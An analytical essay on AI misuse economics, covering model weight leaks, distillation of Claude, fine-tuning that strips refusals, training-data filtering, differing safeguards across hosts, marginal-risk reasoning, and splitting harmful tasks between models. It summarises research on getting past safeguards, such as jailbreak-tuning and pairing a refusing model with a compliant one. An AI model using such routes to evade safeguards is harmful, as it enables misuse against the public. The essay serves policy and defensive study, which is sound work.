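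Neither measure helps if a developer simply gives a customer a readable copy.

### The Mistral leak

In January 2024, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the files of an unfamiliar language model, Miqu-1-70B. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the French company Mistral had openly released, in most early tests by hobbyists. People began to suspect that Mistral had also made Miqu, and some thought the company had leaked it deliberately.

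Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. In the statement, which VentureBeat quoted, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", so by the company's own account, the leak came from a deployer. Even if Mistral's other early-access customers guarded their copies perfectly, the model was no longer secret once the link was on 4chan.

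Mensch's statement also shows why this was a mild case. He described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and the leaked version was quantised. The company had therefore not guarded the model very closely, and it was probably not Mistral's best work. RAND nevertheless cites the incident, along with the March 2023 leak of a Meta language model, to support its statement that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

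The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file's origin. If each customer's copy has a different mark, a developer can find out whose copy leaked. This may make customers more careful, but the developer can trace a leak only after it has happened.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can gain some of a closed-weight model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

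In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. In July 2026, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the US Treasury secretary and the head of the White House science office both described distillation as stealing, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. But Transformer added that nobody outside Moonshot knew how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

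RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, but distilling Claude doesn't give a rival the whole model, as stealing its weights would. The rival needs its own model to train and the computers to train it on. That model learns only from the answers the rival has collected, so it may pick up Claude's skill at programming and miss much of what the rival didn't ask about.

Distillation also fits the weakest-link rule less well, because the rival's gains build up with each exchange. A host with poor account checks gives away only the answers it serves, although a rival would prefer such a host. If a developer sells access through several hosts, the rival can spread its requests among them so that none sees the whole campaign. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in ordinary use. Account limits would therefore have to be tight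 to stop such a campaign, and the hosts would do better to compare records. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, since the service has to send answers to its users.

How much a rival learns from each answer can also change. In October 2026, researchers at Xint reported a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer, from one model to another. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that this could make distillation cheaper. OpenAI can repair a flaw in its own service to protect future answers, but a rival could still train on any answers it had already collected.

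### After a leak

A thief may keep the weights private. An intelligence agency, for instance, would have little reason to share them with criminals or rival states. The other hosts should then keep protecting their copies, because a second theft could put the model in more hands.

If someone publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight in practice. RAND says securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. The hosts still have to protect their customers' messages.

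People can remove the safeguards from any model with public weights, so a developer that plans to publish one can test beforehand what people could do with it once the safeguards are gone. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, and cancel the release if the tests go badly. The developer of a closed-weight model may have relied instead on account checks and filters around the service, which don't restrict people running stolen weights.

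Miqu's users received a reduced-quality copy with no licence. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, they asked Mensch for the full-precision version, and one proposed the licence "apache-2.0-but-leaked". Mistral could have published a better version or a proper licence, but it could not recall or update the copies people had already downloaded.

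## Do one host's safeguards matter once the weights are public?

The host of an open-weight model can check who its customers are, filter their requests and the model's answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. But these measures don't affect anyone who downloads the model, so they protect the public only from people who are unable or unwilling to run their own copy.

### The misuser's cheapest route

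Suppose n hosts offer the same model. Using host i costs a misuser pᵢ, the price of the service, plus gᵢ, the cost of getting past its safeguards with false accounts, reworded requests and wasted time. Running a private copy costs r for the hardware and t for tampering with the model until it stops refusing. A misuser who can take any of these routes will pay the lowest of the totals:

C = min(p₁ + g₁, p₂ + g₂, …, pₙ + gₙ, r + t)

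The misuse goes ahead if it is worth more than C to the person planning it.

As an invented example, suppose the route through a careful host costs $5,000, the route through a lax host costs $800, and a private copy costs $300.

| Situation | Careful host | Lax host | Private copy | Misuser pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | 800 | 300 | 300 |
| Careful host doubles its cost to misusers | 10,000 | 800 | 300 | 300 |
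| Lax host becomes as strict as the careful one | 5,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Tampering becomes harder | 5,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Nobody can run a private copy | 5,000 | 800 | none | 800 |
| No private copies, and both hosts are strict | 5,000 | 5,000 | none | 5,000 |

Strengthening only the careful host's safeguards doesn't raise the misuser's cost, and strengthening both hosts' safeguards wouldn't raise it either while a private copy costs $300. Without private copies, the cost would rise only to $800, because the lax host would then be the cheapest route.

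This is the weakest-link rule, except that the least-protected deployer is the misuser, who becomes a deployer by downloading the model. In Varian's version of the game, a hospital could gain by paying for a small shop's security. That wouldn't work here, because the misuser doesn't want safeguards.

The hosts can't change r + t. The developer can raise t only through how it trains the model before release, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.

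### How hard it is to remove refusals

Most tampering is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Developers have tried to make models that resist it, but people can undo the current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

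Inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers usually break even the best defences within several hundred, according to a review cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Each team had chosen its own attacks and measure of success, so Hossain and colleagues put 21 open-weight models, most of them from the Llama and Qwen families, through the same nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning on harmful data, and one altered the model's internal signals while it was running.

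The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that depends on whether the model complies with a harmful request and on how specific and convincing its answer is. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but is too impaired to be useful. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's score on the general test dropped from 59% to 18%.

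The worst tampering gave each of the 21 models a harmfulness score above 0.74, with little loss of ability. A form of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to give in to a certain style of manipulative prompt, produced the highest score in 14 of the models and averaged 0.84. Straightforward fine-tuning on harmful examples was close behind, at 0.81 to 0.82, so a misuser doesn't need the most sophisticated method.

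Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The most successful defence, TAR, simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the model with TAR scored only 18% on the general test, against about 45% for the original. Some of the lost marks were for answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score to only 24%. Few deployers would choose a model that had lost this much ability when the undefended one is also free.

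Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The researchers tuned one defence, Booster, to resist a deliberately weakened attack, and it cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack still produced scores of at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences they tuned. Such defences might stop a careless tamperer, but a persistent one can try more settings.

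Most of the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A few trials on larger models gave no sign that size helps. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. All the tested models were much smaller than the largest open-weight models, which have around a trillion parameters.

Most misusers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because somebody else has already done it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once one person publishes such a model, everyone else only has to download it, so tampering is a best-shot game for the attackers.

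Some misuse doesn't require modifying the model. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five unmodified open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters on seven kinds of unethical request. The models complied with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of requests to design surveillance systems. One of them, Mistral Nemo, produced a surveillance design every time. A misuser who wants that kind of help has no safeguards to remove, so t is zero.

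### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily because the information needed to answer is still in the model's weights. A developer could instead try to train a model that never acquires that information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter had up to two stages. The first let through any document with fewer than two matches to a list of specialist terms, which was more than 90% of all documents. In the second, a small language model read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. This stage used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list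 had caught, about 8% to 9% of the total.

They tested the models with questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous. Multiple-choice questions can be misleading, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general ability showed no clear decline.

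The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Defences that developers add after training had failed at least ten times sooner. Harmless fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the main rival defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

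This result is less impressive when measured in money. The attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which would cost $136 if each rents for $4 an hour (an assumed price, since rents vary). The misuser would also have to collect the right text, which may be harder, and a larger model would cost more to retrain. The experiment shows that filtering survives an attack an individual could afford, but not whether it would survive one with a budget of $100,000.

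Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the summaries with fine-tuning defeated all the researchers' defences.

How much this matters depends on what the misuser can find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can look up the dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact but is less clear for a long task, where a novice may have all the papers and not know how to connect them. The experiment can't settle this, because each summary contained the answer to its question.

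Casper and O'Brien, who led the filtering experiment, are cautious about how widely its results apply. In their review, Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, grouped into five areas: choosing training data, making models resistant to tampering, testing models after tampering, releasing models in stages, and tracing where copies go and how people use them.

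Filtering training data seems to work when the aim is to remove a whole field of science. It has done little against general tendencies such as abusive language, or against narrow scientific topics, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter for because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Larger models may also need stricter filters, since they can learn more from the few documents the filters miss and might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until after a long and expensive training run.

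Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so tamper-resistance can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. In the route model, developers can raise t but can't make it infinite.

Releasing a model in stages temporarily removes the private route. The developer first offers the model only through a service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if it sees nothing alarming. During the first stage, the misuser in the example would have to pay at least $800, with the exact amount depending on the hosts' safeguards.

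### One model at many hosts

Hosts of the same open-weight model don't all provide the same service. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied 29 hosts available through AI Ping, a Chinese service that directs requests to different hosts. Of these, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price, but they differed widely in speed, how much text the model could take in at once, and how they reported errors. Several of the authors are on the AI Ping team, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

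Because the hosts charge similar prices, p barely affects which one a misuser picks. The choice depends mainly on g, and 23 hosts give the misuser many chances to find one with a low g. If each host independently had a 90% chance of having good safeguards, the chance that all 23 did would be about 9%. A service that passes requests to many hosts also makes it easier to find one with weak safeguards, because one account may be enough to try several hosts.

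Li and colleagues didn't test refusals, but they say refusals could differ between hosts because a host may add filters, insert its own instructions, fine-tune the model or quantise it. Customers usually can't see which of these a host has done, and the model's name doesn't prove that the host is running the original weights.

Some hosts filter prompts. *Code as a Weapon*, a 2026 study of how models respond to requests for malicious code, used gpt-oss-120b as one of several judges to sort the requests. It reports that the host's content filter rejected 123 prompts before they reached the model. Of these, 115 came from a collection of 520 harmful requests, so the filter stopped only 22% of that collection. The prompts it stopped came from researchers who only wanted the model to classify them. A misuser could send the same prompts to another host, or to a private copy, where no filter would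 intervene.

Other hosts appear to filter much less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares how 16 models respond to the same 200 prompts, sent through the routing service OpenRouter. Providers blocked some exchanges, leaving the user with no text from the model. This happened with 9.5% of prompts for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, and 3% for versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen could still refuse in their own words, but their hosts visibly blocked none of the prompts.

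A host can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hosts often quantise models, and *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes harmful requests that a model refused at full precision but answered in full after compression to 4 bits, with no special prompting. The effect of compression varies by model. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, lost at most 2% of its refusals when the researchers deleted a fifth of its weights. Fine-tuning a model for customer service carries a similar risk. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data raised harmfulness scores.

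Outdated software can also change a model's behaviour. In 2025, gpt-oss-120b did worse on a test of ability at Microsoft's Azure than at some other hosts. The programmer Simon Willison reported Microsoft's explanation that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's reasoning effort setting. Microsoft fixed the fault, but it had gone unnoticed until somebody compared the hosts. A fault that affected refusals rather than the quality of answers could easily go unnoticed too.

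The largest measured difference in refusals between two routes to a model involves a closed-weight model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The name is not the model* describes a test that sent it 100 harmful requests, once through OpenRouter and once directly through Google, with instructions that pushed it to comply. A panel of 11 language models judged that it gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. Almost all of the difference came from requests about matters such as fraud, hacking and misinformation. For the 14 most serious requests, which included some about weapons of mass harm, the model complied twice by one route and once by the other.

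This was one person's test of one model, and compliance through OpenRouter fell sharply over the next twelve days even though the version name stayed the same. The test still shows that people can get very different treatment from nominally the same model. None of these studies directly measures how much refusals vary across hosts of a single open-weight model. The evidence on filters, compression and faulty software suggests that the variation could be large, and a host that tested well may behave differently a month later.

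### Whom a host can still stop

Many misusers can't take some routes, or won't bother to, although the route model assumes they can take any of them. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that anyone running an open-weight model can trivially switch off the filters released with it, but still recommends these filters as protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers.

Suppose, as a variation on the earlier example, that 100 people want to misuse the model and each would pay up to $1,000. Ten of them know how to run a private copy for $300. The other 90 can only use a host, so they use the lax one, which costs them $800. If the lax host tightens its safeguards until getting past them costs $1,500, all 90 give up and the ten carry on. If the careful host tightens its safeguards instead, nobody gives up.

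Hosts' safeguards can therefore prevent a great deal of misuse even when private copies are cheap. The weakest-link rule still applies among the hosts, because the 90 will go to whichever host is easiest to fool. The ten who remain may also do more damage than the 90 would have, since people who can run and modify a model are probably more capable in other ways. A government worried about the volume of clumsy fraud has good reason to care about hosts' filters, but the filters would help much less against a few skilled and determined people.

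A host can also notice suspicious patterns in what its customers do and give its records to the police, but nobody monitors private copies this way.

Ordinary users also benefit from a host's safeguards. Someone who asks a hosted model for advice during a personal crisis isn't trying to get around its safeguards or download another copy, so the safeguards that matter for them are those of the host they are using, even if its competitors are lax.

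The hardware needed to run large models might keep more people dependent on hosts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, far more than a home computer has. Four H200 processors, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the weights with little room to spare, so a practical system would probably use eight.

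Most individuals can't afford to buy eight such processors, but they can afford to rent them. At the assumed $4 an hour each, eight cost $32 an hour, or $320 for ten hours. Even at $10 an hour each, the ten hours would cost $800. The rental company may ask for identification and a payment card, but it doesn't normally monitor what its customers' programs do, so it wouldn't see the prompts.

The cost is a bigger obstacle for someone who needs the model all the time. Running the eight processors for a year would cost about $280,000 at the lower price. A host spreads that expense over many customers and charges each only for the text they use. A misuser with a long-running operation and a modest income therefore has a strong reason to stay with a host and put up with its safeguards.

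This argument is weaker for any task a smaller model can do. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on many laptops, and one with 70 billion needs about 35. Distillation can give models of this size some of a larger model's skill. Hossain and colleagues easily tampered with models in this range. Such a model could write a convincing scam email, so a fraudster who sends thousands a day has little need for rented processors or a host.

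The smaller model on a laptop can't do every job. The route model takes the minimum only over routes that lead to the result the misuser wants, so if only the largest model can do the job, the laptop is excluded and the choice is between a host and a rented machine. For a job that takes an afternoon, the rented machine costs a few hundred dollars, and the host's safeguards will stop only people who can't set one up. If the job takes months, renting costs more, and the safeguards will stop more people.

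## Do one developer's safeguards matter when other models are available?

Someone who can't get past one model's safeguards may be able to misuse a different model instead. The easiest route to misuse then depends on every model capable of the task, including rival developers' models.

### What one release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people can already do. If S is the set of models and other tools already available, and R(S) is the risk of harm from all of them, the marginal risk of releasing a model m is

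R(S with m) − R(S)

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by comparing them with closed-weight models and older technology such as web search.

How much one developer's safeguards matter depends on which models are already public. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% without AI models and 3% once any sufficiently capable model is public. The first developer to publish such a model raises the chance by two percentage points. If a second developer publishes an equally capable model a week later, the chance stays at 3%, even though the second model is just as dangerous as the first.

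Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. The assessor describes the threat and who would carry it out, the risk without open-weight models, the existing defences, the evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, how easily new defences could counter it, and the assumptions behind the assessment. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their view, none of the six could show by itself that open-weight models had increased the risk, though being incomplete didn't make the studies wrong.

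They then judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, nobody had shown that criminals were using open-weight models for this, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop, and several incidents had already harmed people.

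The first of these judgements is from February 2024 and assumes that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. It needs redoing for current models. The British and American government testing institutes have since evaluated Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped develop working attacks on software without objecting.

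The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open-weight models don't systematically compare them with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because people may fine-tune the model afterwards.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled misuser could. They assumed this misuser had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

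The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability, as expected from the tampering results for other models. They then made two specialised versions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They trained one on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and the other on 264 hacking puzzles.

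They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed-weight o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would therefore probably be below that level too.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the specialised version beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from using the browser. The hacking version also scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

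According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether misusers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. Its internal safety advisers concluded that they couldn't. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

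The second answer is less well supported than the first. It relies on comparing the ordinary gpt-oss, without its browser, with the other open-weight models. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, both the ordinary and the specialised gpt-oss clearly beat all three of those models. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the specialised version scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

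The researchers also didn't give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what a misuser could already do with those models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. A fairer test would have been expensive because it required repeating the training for every rival model.

A harder problem for OpenAI's argument is that existing models may already be too capable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that on the test of practical biological knowledge, the best open-weight and closed-weight models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. A new model can therefore perform close to expert level while adding almost nothing to what those models can already do.

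### When small increases add up

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can build up even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose 20 successive releases each add half a percentage point to the yearly risk of an attack. Each developer compares its model with the models that were public the week before, finds a marginal risk of 0.5 points and releases it, but together the 20 releases add ten points.

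*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises with every release. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, for instance at 2023 technology. In the example, the twentieth developer would report an increase of 0.5 points against the post-AI baseline and ten against the pre-AI one. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

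A defender of the moving baseline can reply that the twentieth developer controls only its own release. If it holds back, the 9.5 points from earlier releases remain and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. Defences may also improve between releases, in which case the increases don't simply add up. Kapoor and colleagues also say they never meant their framework to decide releases by itself, since it doesn't weigh the benefits or cover risks nobody has thought of.

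This reply works for a single developer that takes everyone else's behaviour as given. It doesn't help a government that can influence all 20, and it can make individual contributions look misleadingly small. The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risk-taking. A comment on the post imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% risk of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Stopping any one of them reduces it only to 96%, so each could claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points.

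Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if no single release adds much. Under an absolute limit, a developer would have to withhold the release that would cross it, even if that release adds no more risk than earlier ones did. Absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare, which leaves developers with little evidence. For marginal risk, they can compare two models on the same test.

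### Lowering safeguards to match a rival

Developers can apply the same reasoning to safeguards on closed-weight models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the safety policies that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

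Without such a promise, the least careful developer could set the standard for the whole industry, as in the weakest-link game. Even with the promise, a developer needs to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle to assess this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

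Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same after a developer lowered its safeguards to a rival's level:

- Misusers know about the rival's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

The first two conditions often don't hold for inexperienced misusers, who may know only the most famous chatbot. And none of the conditions covers accidents. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using it, so a second careless developer harms more people.

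### Two models used together

The third condition fails if someone can split a harmful task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using models that are now old. They paired a capable closed-weight model that refused harmful requests with a weaker open-weight model that usually didn't. The capable model did the difficult but harmless part of each task, and the weaker one did the easy but harmful part.

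In one experiment, researchers used 300 tasks, based on 100 programming questions, that each called for a working program with a chosen security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. The researchers also had each model do the whole task alone, both in one request and divided into parts, to check whether any improvement came from combining models or simply from dividing the work.

| Open-weight model | Best success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
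|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B usually complied but wasn't good enough at programming. Together they succeeded on 43% of the tasks, though testing either model alone would have suggested almost no danger. The gain was much smaller for Mixtral, and pairing it with the weakest version of Claude 3 gave no improvement.

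The gain for Llama is so large that errors by the GPT-4 judge are unlikely to explain it. But a language model also wrote the questions, so the exact rates may not carry over to real attacks, and they don't describe current models. A newer open-weight model may be able to do both parts itself, which would leave less reason to combine it with another model.

The experiment shows why R(S with m) can exceed R(S) by much more than the risk of m used alone. A weak open-weight model may seem harmless compared with a powerful closed-weight one and still perform the harmful steps that the powerful model refuses. The powerful model's developer can't easily prevent this through refusal training, because the requests that model receives are harmless in themselves. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing after release, since any new model could be dangerous in combination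 with an old one.

### How much time safeguards buy

Safeguards on the most capable closed-weight models can still delay misuse when the difficult part of a job is recognisably harmful. The delay lasts until an open-weight model can do the same job, or until a rival developer offers an equally capable closed-weight model with poor safeguards.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed-weight models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of ability, and the average gap on that index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

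The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

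Neither estimate necessarily applies to biology, or even to every kind of hacking, because the lag varies by task. On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, for example, the lag was about seven months, well above Epoch's general average. Someone misusing a model wants it to do one particular task, and an open-weight model may become able to do that task much earlier or later than the average suggests.

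Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. If the same factor applied to Epoch's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. But private tests may exaggerate the gap because, according to the analysis, the people running them may use open-weight models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

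As a rough illustration, suppose a new ability would lead to ten serious attacks a month if anyone could use it freely. Safeguards that stop 90% of them would prevent 36 attacks during a four-month lag. Stopping 99% instead would prevent about four more. Extending the lag to seven months, with safeguards still stopping 90%, would prevent another 27. Some attackers may wait out the lag, so the lasting benefit depends partly on what defenders do in that time.

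If open-weight models stay four months behind closed-weight ones, a closed-weight developer that keeps improving its models will always have some with abilities that open-weight models lack. Its safeguards matter for those abilities, but safeguards on a year-old model may do little against anyone who can run a current open-weight one.

### The chance that somebody publishes

The lag ends when a single developer publishes a sufficiently capable model, whatever the others decide. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is

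1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

With three developers the overall chance would be 27%, and with 20 it would be 88%. To keep the overall chance at 10% with ten developers, each would have to reduce its own chance to about 1%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can happen even when nobody is reckless or selfish. In their model, every member of a group wants the best outcome for everyone and estimates the value of an action, with some error. Each acts if its own estimate is positive, so the action goes ahead if the most optimistic member thinks it is good, even when the average estimate is negative. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that members of such a group should give weight to the group's judgement, for instance by following a majority view. A developer has some reason to doubt its own estimate if it is the only one that thinks a release is safe.

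The 65% figure holds only if the developers make mistakes independently. But they read the same research and use many of the same tests, so their mistakes may have a common cause. As with breaches, a common cause makes it less likely that at least one developer publishes and more likely that all of them do. The chance of at least one release would be about 43% if half of each developer's risk came from a shared mistake, and 10% if all of it did.

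Developers also influence one another's decisions. One that sees nine capable rivals holding back may do the same, which would lower the chance of a first release. Competition could raise that chance if a developer fears that a rival is about to publish. After the first release, the next one adds less risk, so other developers may follow. Their doing so doesn't change the chance that somebody publishes, but it makes several releases more likely than in the calculation that assumes independent decisions.

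The calculation also treats all ten developers as equally likely to publish, but some have built their business on open-weight models while others have never released one. If one developer has a 91% chance of publishing and the other nine have 1% each, the average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes is about 92%. If the nine cautious developers ruled out publishing, that chance would fall only to 91%.

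## Does an attack worked out on one copy work on the others?

An attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by slightly altering the colours of a photograph or adding faint noise to a recording. Finding an alteration that works usually takes many small adjustments guided by the model's internal calculations, so attackers prefer to work on a model they have downloaded. Attack transfer means that an attack prepared on one model also works on another. If attacks often transfer, attackers can use a public model to prepare attacks on other deployers' models, including closed-weight ones.

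### Why attacks transfer

A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is. An attacker changes the input in the direction that raises the loss of the practice model fastest. For a small change of size ε, the loss of a second model then rises by about

ε × s × cos θ

where s is the second model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, and θ is the angle between the directions that do the most damage to the two models. For exact copies θ is zero, so the attack has its full effect. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees none.

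Attacks can transfer from one model to another because developers train their models on similar data, and the models come to rely on similar internal features. If the models learned unrelated things, attacks would rarely transfer, because an image contains many thousands of numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to a right angle. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's features in place, so a fine-tuned model also inherits many of its base model's weaknesses.

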